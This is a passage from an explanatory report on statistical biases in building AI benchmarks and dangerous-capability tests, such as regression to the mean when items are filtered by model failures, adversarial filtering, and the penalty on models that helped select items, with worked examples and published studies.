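The overstatement also depended on which item property guided the selection. With 500 people, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, but the estimated discriminations correlated at only about 0.73. When Olea and colleagues chose items by matching difficulty to ability and ignored discrimination, the overstatement almost disappeared, but the ability estimates were less accurate. Starting with nearly random items and giving information more weight as the test went on reduced the overstatement without that loss of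 accuracy. For AI tests, this suggests that keeping the items that best separate strong models from weak ones carries more risk of overstatement than dropping items by pass rate, although pass rates from a very small panel are noisy too.

The usual remedy is *cross-validation*, which means selecting items on one set of answers and judging the result on another. The profession's main reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). *The Test Development Process*, which cites the *Standards* by number, says that test builders need cross-validation studies if they choose items mainly from data, because results from one study are usually unstable. According to the *Credentialing checklist*, the 1999 edition of the *Standards* also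 puts field testing and item selection after the builders have settled the test's purpose and specifications.

Under this rule, how much checking the items need depends on how the builder chose them. WMDP's experts selected questions for their content, so those questions would need little checking of this kind. A 25-item test made of the items that best separated a collection of models would need a second trial before anyone relied on it.

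### When the test-takers are AI models

Panels of AI models are tiny by the standards of human testing. The table compares the panels used in several AI projects with the calibration samples in the simulations by Olea and colleagues. Its last two columns give the standard deviation due to chance, on the generous assumption that each model is drawn independently from the population of models.

| Trial group | Size | Chance variation in a pass rate near 50% | Chance variation in a correlation whose true value is zero |
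|---|---|---|---|
| Models for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | 5 | 22 points | 0.50 |
| Models for MMLU-Pro | 8 | 18 points | 0.38 |
| Models in Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 | 9 points | 0.19 |
| Models in Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 4 points | 0.07 |
| Simulated people, smaller sample | 500 | 2 points | 0.04 |
| Simulated people, larger sample | 1,000 | 2 points | 0.03 |

Suppose a panel has four strong models and four weak ones, and the filter keeps an item if at least two more strong models than weak ones solve it. A flawed item that every model has a 50% chance of solving would still pass about one time in seven. Among such items that pass, the strong models would on average have solved 78% and the weak ones 22%, purely by chance. With 250 strong and 250 weak people, chance would practically never produce the 50-percentage-point gap that the filter requires.

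The models are also related, so a second model from the same line adds less evidence about an item than an unrelated model would. In survey statistics, a sample made up of equal clusters of m members, whose answers correlate at r within each cluster, has an effective size equal to the total number of members divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. Thirty models in five lines of six, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 within each line, would give about as much evidence as nine unrelated models. Nobody knows the right value of r for dangerous-capability items, and it may well vary by subject.

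Unlike a person, an AI model can be asked the same question a hundred times without tiring or learning the answer. Fresh runs can show how much of an item's result came from luck in the answers, and how far scores rise when the items the filter chose are run again. But a hundred runs of eight models provide evidence only about those eight. If an item separates them because of a quirk in how one developer trains its models, more runs will show the same separation. Cross-validation that can detect this requires models from outside the panel, preferably from other model lines.

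The hardest condition to meet is that the trial sample should represent the people the test is intended for, a standard included in the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003). A school can meet it by trying questions on this year's pupils, since next year's will be about as able. Some testing programs go further and include unscored trial questions in live exams. But the builders of a dangerous-capability test mainly want to grade models that do not exist yet and will probably be more capable than any model on the trial panel.

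This weakens calibration at both ends of the scale. The item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 provides about one forty-eighth as much information about a later model with ability 4 as about a test-taker with ability 0.5. If each test had a hundred such items, the later model would make on average about one mistake every two tests and a successor with ability 5 about one every nine, so an evaluator could hardly tell them apart.

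At the hard end, builders cannot use the panel's results to distinguish an item just out of reach from one far beyond it. For example, eight unrelated models with ability 1 might try two items with a = 1.5, one with difficulty 4 and the other with difficulty 6. The chance that all eight fail is about 92% for the first item and more than 99% for the second, so the builders would most likely see no correct answers on either. Yet a later model with ability 5 would solve the first 82% of the time and the second only 18% of the time. If a threshold depends on such items, its position on the ability scale is largely a guess.

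Items may not work the same way for successive generations of models. A new training method might help a lot with reading laboratory images but little with planning experiments. The items' order of difficulty would then change, and parameters estimated from older models would no longer describe them. Items probably differ even more in how they work for people and for models, which complicates the use of an expert baseline. A model may answer correctly by recalling papers and a virologist by remembering failed experiments, so equal scores need not mean equal ability. Checking each item would require comparing people and models of the same ability, which would take far more specialists than these tests have had.

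Evaluators can test some of these assumptions with anchor items, a common set given to both the old panel and new models. They then check whether the order of difficulty is the same for both groups. The anchors must include items that the new models still fail, because evaluators can't measure how far apart two groups are with an item that everyone solves. A filter that removes every item the panel failed would delete some of the best candidates for anchors.

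Evaluators can also link two tests by giving both to the same test-takers. People learn and forget between exams, but a stored copy of a model that runs with the same settings and tools has the same ability a year later. If a developer keeps the old models available, evaluators can run them on a new test and place its items on the old scale. This works only over the range of abilities that the old models span, so it cannot place the hardest new items.

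The psychometric studies do not examine what happens when test-takers are graded on items chosen using their own answers, as can happen in AI testing. In the simulations by Olea and colleagues, the people who took the final tests had not taken part in the calibration. The finding that ability estimates stayed nearly unbiased therefore does not show that a model gets a fair score on a test its own answers helped to select.

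## How much of a filtered test's difficulty is chance?

A model that failed an item during piloting may solve it the next day without having changed. A filter that keeps failed items therefore keeps some that the model failed only through bad luck, and the model's score on those items tends to rise when it runs again. This is *regression to the mean*, in which a result picked for being extreme is usually followed by a less extreme one. When the filter uses a single attempt per item, luck can account for most of the difficulty that the filter appears to add.

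### One unchanged model

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, a model's chance of solving each item, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the model averages 50% on the pool. The builders run it once and keep only the items it fails, about 500, so its score on those items at selection is 0%.

The kept items are harder than the pool, since the model fails an item more often when p is low. But an item that the model solves 80% of the time still has a one-in-five chance of being kept. On a fresh run, the model would solve about 167 of the 500 kept items, or 33%.

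This figure comes from a short calculation. If attempts are independent, the model fails an item k times running with probability (1 − p)^k. The pool has equal numbers of items at every value of p, so the mix of items in the kept set is proportional to (1 − p)^k, and the average p among them is

∫ p(1 − p)^k dp / ∫ (1 − p)^k dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The bottom integral equals 1/(k + 1), which is also the share of the pool that the filter keeps. In the top integral, writing p as 1 − (1 − p) gives 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), which equals 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Dividing the top by the bottom gives 1/(k + 2).

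| Failures in a row needed to keep an item | Items kept from 1,000 | Score at selection | Expected score on a fresh run | Share of the apparent drop due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 333 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 8 | 111 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 18 | 53 | 0% | 5% | 10% |

The last column compares two changes in the model's score. With one attempt per item, the filter seems to lower the score by 50 points, from 50% to 0%, but the model regains 33 of those points on a fresh run, so only the other 17 reflect harder items.

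Repeated attempts shrink the effect, but the expected fresh score after k attempts per item, 1/(k + 2), never reaches zero. A larger pool does not reduce the effect. With one attempt per item, the expected fresh score is 33% whether the builders start with 100 items or 100,000.

Requiring more failures also makes the test harder and smaller, which the builders may not want. They could instead run the model ten times on each item and keep the items it solves at most twice. In the same pool, this rule keeps 27% of the items, and the model's expected score on new runs is 17%, the same as when they keep only items it failed four times in a row. But its score on the selection runs is 10% instead of 0%, which gives the builders a much better initial estimate of the test's difficulty.

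With several models on the panel, how much of the difficulty is chance depends on how alike the models are. If four models have exactly the same chance of solving each item, one failure from each counts the same as four failures by one model. If the other three models' results carry no information about the fourth, only its own failure counts. So in this pool, a filter that keeps items all four models fail would leave each model with an expected fresh score between 17% (the first case) and 33% (the second).

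### How much models' answers vary

The even spread of p simplifies the algebra, but real pools may differ. At one extreme, the model always solves some items and never solves the rest. A single attempt then sorts them perfectly, and a fresh run gives the same results. At the other extreme, the model has a 50% chance on every item, so the filter picks items by luck alone and the score on a fresh run returns to 50%.

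*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) models the spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β), and the spread is even when both parameters equal 1. After k failures in a row, the expected fresh score is α/(α + β + k). The share of the apparent drop due to chance is (α + β)/(α + β + k), so it grows as the items become more alike. The next table applies these formulas to three pools on which the model averages 50%.

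| Pool | α and β | Fresh score after 1 failure | Fresh score after 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most items nearly always solved or nearly always failed | 0.1 | 8% | 2% |
| Even spread | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| Most items close to a coin toss | 10 | 48% | 42% |

Where current models fall in this table probably depends on the test. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when users switch between commercial models, screened 11 benchmarks by asking three models 30 items from each, ten times per item. In each of the three benchmarks the study went on to use, at least one model gave both right and wrong answers to at least 35% of the screened items. These benchmarks were chosen partly for that variability, so 35% is too high an estimate for benchmarks in general.

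Leading models still fail some tasks that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) investigates whether the models lack the ability or have it but use it inconsistently. Repeated attempts at each question can help distinguish these explanations, which a single attempt cannot do.

Builders can check which kind of pool they have. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a Beta-based model to ten answers per question, and builders could use the same approach to estimate a filter's effect before applying it. If they have already filtered the pool, they can rerun the piloted model on the questions they kept.

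### A test built from failures

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a well-known test with this kind of filter. It measures academic knowledge and bars questions about weapons of mass destruction, so its relevance to dangerous-capability tests is an inference. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe checking each submission against several leading models of the time and sending it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter, and the final exam has 2,500.

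The models used in the panel still scored above zero on the finished exam. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the models' answers and warn that small score increases near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Regression to the mean may not explain all of it. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and these could pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Guessing among five options yields 20%, so the rule allowed multiple-choice questions to add up to 4.8 points to the panel's average from the start. The four models averaged just under 5% at launch. Their true score at selection was probably lower than the rule allowed, but the published figures do not show by how much.

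Either way, the effect was small compared with the 33% in the worked example. A small effect would be expected if most of the questions were far beyond these models, because chance has little influence on the results when p is close to zero.

More items can pass the filter by luck if a submission system lets contributors retry. Suppose a model solves an item 90% of the time, and the writer keeps resubmitting it with only cosmetic changes until the model fails. The item has a 41% chance of getting through within five tries. Test builders can prevent this by counting every attempt on an item, including attempts on earlier versions.

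### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The most detailed measurements of this kind of error come from older work on image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set, and found that classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original.

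They had tried to make the two sets equally hard. For each candidate photograph, at least ten online workers marked whether it matched its label. The share who said yes is the photograph's *selection frequency*, and photographs with a high selection frequency tend to be easier for classifiers. The team picked new photographs so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. The average was 73% for the new set and 71% for the old one, so the new set looked slightly easier if anything.

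*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in those measurements. The new photographs came from a pool that probably contained many more poor matches than ImageNet did. Among the candidates that seven in ten workers accepted, more had scored too high by chance than too low, because more of the pool truly belonged below that level than above it. The ImageNet photographs had already been through one round of selection, so the same 70% score indicated a better match.

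The new set's average had appeared to be 2 points above the old set's, but when Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs to 40 new workers each, it was 4.5 points below (80.7% against 85.2%). Both averages were much higher than before, probably because the team had screened its workers more carefully. To rule out a difference between workers as the cause, they also reanalysed the 2019 data. They selected photographs using five workers' judgements, checked them against the remaining workers' judgements, and found that the first group's average was 2 to 3 points too high. When they matched the sets using five workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap widened from 12 to 14 points.

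Their starting figure for the drop in accuracy was 11.7 points, close to the average of 11.8 that Recht and colleagues report. Adjusting for the new selection frequencies reduced the drop to 5.7 points, but some bias remained because even 40 workers give a noisy reading. A standard statistical correction reduced it to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Noise in the selection therefore explains between half and three-quarters of the original drop, depending on the method.

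This fits the 2019 paper's explanation that the new photographs were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to small variations in how people label images, and the later work identified a specific mechanism.

The noise here was in people's judgements of photographs, whereas a filter on a dangerous-capability test would use models' answers, but the arithmetic is closely related. In a simplified version of the ImageNet case, Engstrom and colleagues show that the matched set is a blend of the intended photographs and unfiltered candidates, with the unfiltered candidates weighted (α + β)/(α + β + n), where n is the number of workers. The previous tables use the same formula for the share due to chance, with attempts in place of workers. If α and β are both 2, unfiltered candidates make up 29% of the blend with ten workers and 9% with forty.

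### Choosing and scoring with the same answers

Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain why nobody could see the problem in the matched averages. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with the fair coins that came up heads every time. The two groups have identical recorded flips, so only new flips can reveal the difference.

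*Circular analysis* means using the same data to choose something and to measure it, an error that Cureton mocked in 1950. Li applies the term to scoring models on items chosen with their own outputs. In the worked example, the 0% at selection is circular. It correctly records what happened in the pilot, but it is useless as an estimate of what the model can do on the kept items. Fresh runs solve this problem for the panel's models. Li found that a panel member's loss on one coding benchmark fell from 4.05 to 1.24 points on answers that had not been used to choose the items, though these answers also used a different prompt format. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* took a similar precaution by leaving the answers used for screening out of its main analysis.

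Two papers from late 2026 measure the opposite of this error. When somebody picks the best of several noisy scores, that score is usually too high, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) study it in public leaderboards, where the scores are used to pick a model. Hu and Tang (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026) study systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better.

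Xu and colleagues estimate that the top scores on 14 leaderboards were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, their correction lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

Their correction repeatedly draws a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how much higher the winner scores on the sample than on all the tasks. They tested it by picking a winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations where they knew each model's true ability, the average error fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the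 correction removes the average bias but not the ordinary noise.

The errors were much larger when selection used few items. In the main experiment by Hu and Tang, systems that tested their rewrites on the same 16 items throughout had final scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, systems started with a competent instruction and used 16 items. Their reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but their accuracy on the unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

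Hu and Tang tried two remedies. The first was *shrinkage*, which pulls the winner's measured advantage towards the average of its competitors. In a test with 16 items, this cut the average overstatement from 5.0 points to within 0.6 points of zero. Over complete runs it also removed most of the average error, but errors for particular combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The second remedy was to score the first and last instructions on 64 items that the system had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

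These sizes do not apply to item filters, because the papers select models and instructions using scores averaged over many items. A filter judges each item on a few answers, so each decision is much noisier. The bias also reverses direction if the filter keeps failures, because the score at selection is then too low. Xu and colleagues can halve the winner's excess by using about four times as many tasks, but reducing regression to the mean in an item filter requires more answers per item, not more items in the pool.

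The remedies should carry over better. To split the data, evaluators can filter on one set of runs and score the model on another. To apply shrinkage, they can replace an item's observed pass rate with an estimate that allows for luck. If difficulty is spread evenly across the pool, an item solved s times in k attempts has an expected pass rate of (s + 1)/(k + 2), so an item failed on all four attempts has an expected pass rate of 17%, not zero.

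### A higher score from the same model

Suppose builders keep the 200 items that a model failed four times in a row, and publish its score as 0%. A few months later, an evaluator runs the same model again and gets about 17%. With 200 items, sampling error is only about 3 points, so the increase would pass a standard significance test. If the builders had set a threshold at 10% because no existing model could solve any of the items, the unchanged model would now be over it.

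The 0% could do more harm before anyone reruns the model, because it makes these tasks look beyond the model's reach. Under the same assumptions, ten more attempts at each item would produce at least one correct answer on about two-thirds of the items. Someone trying to misuse the model could exploit this wherever they can tell a working answer from a faulty one.

Filters that keep successes produce the opposite error. If builders run the model once on the original pool and drop everything it fails, it scores 100% at selection but is expected to score only 67% on a fresh run. An improved successor could score 80% and look worse than its predecessor, which scored 100%. More attempts reduce this error too. *FUSE* (2026), a study of how to pick the best of 50 answers, uses 649 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and leaves out those with no correct answers. With that many answers per question,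 few questions would stay in by luck alone, although dropping the unsolved ones still raises the average.

Regression to the mean happens once, between the pilot and the first fresh run. In the example with 200 items, later runs of the same model would stay around 17%, and a successor that scored 40% would have improved by about 23 points on these items. FUSE reports single-try accuracy of 52.1% on its subset. The subset makes performance look better than the full exam does, but the score is far too high to be explained by the few points of noise that the 2025 panel showed. The suspect part of a rise is the first step up from a score recorded during selection. Builders can remove it by running the panel's models once more on the kept set and publishing those scores as the starting point.

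## Does a filter count against the models that took part in it?

When builders drop the items that piloted models solve, they keep some items that a given model failed by chance and others that it fails every time. Running the model again corrects for the chance failures but not the consistent ones, so the test may stay harder for that model and its relatives than for an equally able, unrelated model. Experiments on ordinary benchmarks confirm this. The penalty can reach several points when builders filter with a few models and grade the same answers they used for filtering. In the most detailed study, it shrinks to a point or two when they grade new answers. Applying these figures to dangerous-capability tests is an inference.

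### Filtering against one model

Early work on this problem used a single model as the filter. By 2020, language models were matching people on several standard tests, partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. AFLite is a procedure for deleting the examples that such patterns give away. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out its steps, in which one model, the *adversary*, supplies a numerical description of each example:

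1. Train the adversary on a small sample of the examples, then set that sample aside.
2. Use the adversary to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split the examples at random, train a simple classifier on the numbers from one part, and let it predict the answers in the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
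5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided their scores reach a cut-off.
6. Repeat from step 3 with what remains, until too few examples reach the cut-off or the dataset is down to its target size.

"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" tested a filter on SNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa, the strongest model tested, scored 92.6% on the full set and 62.6% after a filter that used RoBERTa as the adversary. The same filter also lowered the score of BERT, an older model that took no part in it, from 91.3% to 57.0%. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%.

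The gap between the two models depended on the adversary. BERT trailed RoBERTa by 1.3 points on the full set, by 5.6 points when RoBERTa was the adversary, and by 9.6 points when BERT was. But Le Bras and colleagues also trained the models on filtered data, so these gaps reflect different training as well as a different test.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, separated the two. They trained 18 models on unfiltered data, used each in turn as the adversary to filter four test sets, and graded all 18 on every filtered set. They also changed AFLite so that its simple classifiers never trained on test items. They trained the graded copy of each model separately from the copy that served as the adversary, so the two copies shared only a base model. The experiment is therefore closer to grading a relative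 of a piloted model than the piloted model itself.

Filtering lowered all the scores, and stronger adversaries generally lowered them more. On MNLI, a larger dataset of the same kind as SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next. It changed less on two sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions, where scores stayed further above guessing and the stronger models still tended to score higher.

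Phang and colleagues' results are good evidence that filtering is biased against the adversary's relatives. They compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by its own base model. Most models fell several places and none rose. Only the weakest, which had no room to fall, did not drop. Rankings could also be unstable because filtering leaves hard items on which every model is close to guessing, but that alone would lift weak models about as often as it pushed strong ones down.

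The filter also favoured items that people disagreed about. Five annotators labelled each MNLI item, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full set but 73.2% on the items left by the strongest filter. The dataset accepts an item only if at least three of the five agree, so the lowest possible figure is 60%. Some of these items may be mislabelled and others ambiguous, but either way the comparison between models depends heavily on disputed answers. In a later version of the study, Phang and colleagues (2022) also altered existing examples to defeat a model, and again found that the tests were harder and the rankings unstable.

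### Items written to defeat a model

Builders can also ask people to write items that a particular model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* to build ANLI, a test with the same kind of task as SNLI. Writers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and kept trying until it failed or they ran out of tries. Other people then checked the answers. The model was BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3.

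BERT scored 0% on the round 1 test by design. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. These models still scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing. The team concluded that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

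Their results for retrained models show the bias more clearly. The table gives the accuracy of three models after training on the same data, including ANLI's own training examples. XLNet was not an adversary in any round.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
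| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT and by less than one point on the other two. It beats XLNet by 6 points in round 1 but trails it by 4 in round 3. Each test has only 1,000 or 1,200 items, so a one- or two-point gap could be chance, but a 10-point swing is hard to explain that way.

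Writing questions against a model does not always have such a lasting effect. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, built AdversarialQA, a reading test with separate sets of questions written against three models. When they retrained those models from new random starting points, the new copies did not reliably fail the questions that the originals had failed. Phang and colleagues tested their own set of models on both ANLI and AdversarialQA. Both tests were harder for all the models, and RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the ANLI rounds written against it. But their set included only two of the models that the questions had been written against, and they drew no firm conclusion from these results.

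### Why a panel member's own vote cannot help it

Recent benchmarks more often use a panel of models and count how many of them solve each item. For this kind of filter, Li's proof compares a panel member's score with what it would have scored if an outside model had replaced it on the panel.

The ten virology questions show why a member's own vote cannot help it when the graded answers are the ones that voted. Models A, B, C and D vote, and the filter keeps an item if at most two of them solve it. Items 5 to 10 stay, of which A solves three and the newcomer N solves four. Now suppose N takes A's seat on the panel:

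- B, C and D all solve items 1 and 2, so these go whether A or N casts the fourth vote.
- At most one of B, C and D solves each of items 5 to 10, so these stay either way.
- Exactly two of B, C and D solve items 3 and 4, so the fourth vote decides. A solves both, so A's vote removes both. N solves item 3 but fails item 4, so N's vote removes only item 3.

When N votes, the kept set is items 4 to 10, and A and N each solve four of the seven (57%). When A votes, the kept set has six items, of which A solves three (50%) and N solves four (67%). So the two models tie on the original ten questions and when N votes, but N leads by 17 points when A votes.

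In general, swapping A for N changes the outcome only on borderline items, where one vote decides the outcome, and only if the two models answered differently. On those items, A's vote keeps the item if A failed it and drops it if A solved it, while N's vote would have done the opposite. Compared with N's vote, A's vote can therefore only add items that A failed and remove items that A solved.

Neither change can raise A's score. If A solves s of the n items kept with N's vote, and A's own vote adds e failures and removes l successes, A's score becomes

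(s − l) / (n + e − l)

This fraction is never higher than s/n, because s cannot exceed n. In the example, s is 4, n is 7, e is 0 and l is 1, which gives 3/6.

The argument fails on a fresh run, because A may solve an item that stayed in the test only because A had failed it. The argument also depends on which items the filter keeps. If builders keep only the items that enough models solve, A's vote can only help keep items A solved and remove items A failed, so it can never lower A's score.

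### How large the penalty is

The algebra shows the direction of this *own-vote penalty* but not its size. Li measured the size on archived results from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the published filtering rules. The penalty is the difference between a panel member's score when an outside model replaces it and its score when the same outside model replaces another member.

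| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Own-vote penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because a single model's vote decides fewer items. If pass rates are spread evenly and the models answer independently, the number of other members who solve an item is equally likely to take any value, so a model's vote decides one item in eight on a panel of eight and one in 96 on a panel of 96. On BigCodeBench, the penalty fell roughly in inverse proportion to panel size, but on MMLU it fell more slowly. With four models, it was about 8 to 10 points on both benchmarks.

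BigCodeBench-Hard is a smaller version of BigCodeBench. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), it includes only tasks that fewer than half of the 96 models then on the leaderboard could solve. Each task also had to have a long solution, use more than two software libraries, and resemble questions that programmers had asked online, and 148 tasks met all these criteria. Li compared the order of models on these tasks with their order on the full benchmark. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 swapped places, which is within the range of 615 to 975 that random sets of 148 tasks produce.

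A fresh run should reduce the penalty. Li's closest substitute was a second set of answers to the same BigCodeBench tasks, which come in two prompt formats, one with a detailed specification and one with a shorter instruction. When Li took the panel's votes from answers in one format and graded answers in the other, between 31% and 34% of the penalty remained at every panel size. With votes from eight models' answers to the detailed prompts, those models lost 1.22 points more than models outside the panel.

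That third reflects weaknesses that persist across formats. The other two-thirds comes from both luck and difficulties specific to one format, and one run per format is not enough to separate them. A fresh run with the same prompts would repeat the format-specific difficulties, so more than a third of the penalty might remain.

Some test builders check their filter by running outside models on the tasks they dropped. *AGORA* (2026), a test of reasoning over workplace documents, discarded tasks that all three of its panel models solved. Two outside models solved 92% and 95% of a sample of 102 discarded tasks, compared with 59% and 50% of the retained tasks. *AGORA* treats this as a sign that the discarded tasks were easy for leading models in general and that the panel was reasonably representative.

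The panel models had solved 100% of the discarded tasks, so the filter can still penalize them even though those tasks were clearly easy. A panel member and an outsider might score the same on the whole pool, with the outsider solving 94% of the discarded tasks. The outsider would then be 1.5 points ahead on the remaining tasks if the filter discards a fifth of the pool, and 6 points ahead if it discards half. Running the panel models again on the discarded tasks would show how much of their perfect score was luck.

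### Relatives that never voted

A larger panel gives each model's vote less weight, but it may also contain more models from the same line. On MMLU, related models on the panel added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to a member's penalty, and this extra penalty did not shrink as panels grew.

Li also tested whether models that never voted lose points when others from their line did. For each of seven model lines on BigCodeBench, Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel. One had four models from the line. The other kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from other lines. The panels voted on answers to the detailed prompts, and Li graded answers to the shorter prompts.

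The line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on the set chosen by the concentrated panel than on the other set, after adjusting for the scores of similar models from unaffected lines. Li detected the effect in six of the seven lines, where it ranged from 0.33 to just under 1 point. For Mistral, the seventh line, the estimate was 0.40 points but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This figure probably understates the disadvantage of belonging to a piloted model line, because the comparison panel still included one member of that line and the change of prompt format would have hidden any weakness specific to one format.

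### The case of MMLU-Pro

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, report that they filtered the original MMLU with a panel of only eight models, all of them small and open and half of them from Meta's Llama-2 line. The filter removed 5,886 questions. The team then added new questions from other sources, increased the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the questions and options.

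The panel's original votes are not public, but archived MMLU runs exist for five of the eight models. These are not the runs used for the filter, so testing on them comes close to a fresh-run test. Li compared each model with systems of similar overall accuracy that had no part in the filter. On the 6,580 original questions kept in MMLU-Pro, the five models lost an average of 1.68 points more than those systems. None of the 53,130 comparison groups that Li formed from uninvolved systems showed a loss that large.

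The results varied widely by model. Llama-2-13B lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7B lost 2.02, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each and Yi-6B gained about one. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options, the average loss was similar, at 1.57 points. But about one in seven comparison groups had a loss at least that large, so this result is much weaker evidence of a penalty.

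The effect on rankings is harder to interpret. Among the five panel models and 70 unrelated systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs swapped places between the full set and the surviving questions, compared with the 16 to 39 that random subsets would give. But Li could not identify any pair in which one system was clearly ahead on the full set and the other was clearly ahead on the surviving questions.

Most of the swaps involved systems that were close to guessing. The 31 unrelated systems that scored below 40% on the full set all scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The filter removed most of what these systems could answer, so luck largely decided their order. If two models guess on all 200 questions of a four-option test, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Among the 35 systems that scored at least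 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped places, which is within the range of 1 to 8 for random subsets.

Li established 36 reversals after adding 79 systems descended from the panel models. In each, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Of 770 pairs that matched a Llama-2-7B descendant with an unrelated system, 315 swapped places, compared with 34 to 44 on random subsets with similar difficulty and answer keys. But Li does not attribute the remaining difference to the panel, because the release does not show which questions the panel removed and which the experts removed.

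### What this means for developers and their rivals

A low score hurts a model on a leaderboard but makes it look safer on a dangerous-capability test, so a developer whose models helped filter out solved items may benefit from the penalty. If an eight-model panel had filtered a test as long as SecureBio's 322-question virology test, and BigCodeBench's figures applied, a panel member would lose about 13 questions when graded on the pilot answers used for filtering and about 4 when graded on answers in another format. The evaluator can avoid much of this loss by never grading the pilot answers. Averaging over more runs will not remove the rest, because the bias comes from the choice of items.

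A successor has no pilot answers to reuse, so it should lose less. The 0.66 points for non-voting relatives would be about two questions out of 322, which matters only if the score is very close to a threshold. The loss could be larger if a developer builds a test in-house and pilots it only on its own models, because the whole panel then comes from one line of models. Li did not test such a panel. The nearest evidence is the fall of several ranks in the experiments by Phang and colleagues and RoBERTa's poor results on the later ANLI rounds. Those studies used much smaller models and, in the case of AFLite, a much harsher filter, so they are a reason to check for the effect but a poor guide to its size. A successor trained by very different methods may also share fewer of its predecessor's weaknesses than the relatives in these studies did.

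A rival's model that took no part in the filtering also faces a harder test, but without the added penalty, so it can look more dangerous than a piloted model of equal ability. A test made up mainly of tasks that models failed also magnifies real differences between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark of 642 tasks, has a Hard section of 51 tasks that its builders chose based on models' failures and a further expert audit. OpenAI's Astra solved 46 of these and Google's Gemini solved 30, a gap of 31 percentage points. They tied on the other 591 tasks, so the gap on the whole benchmark was only 2.5 points.

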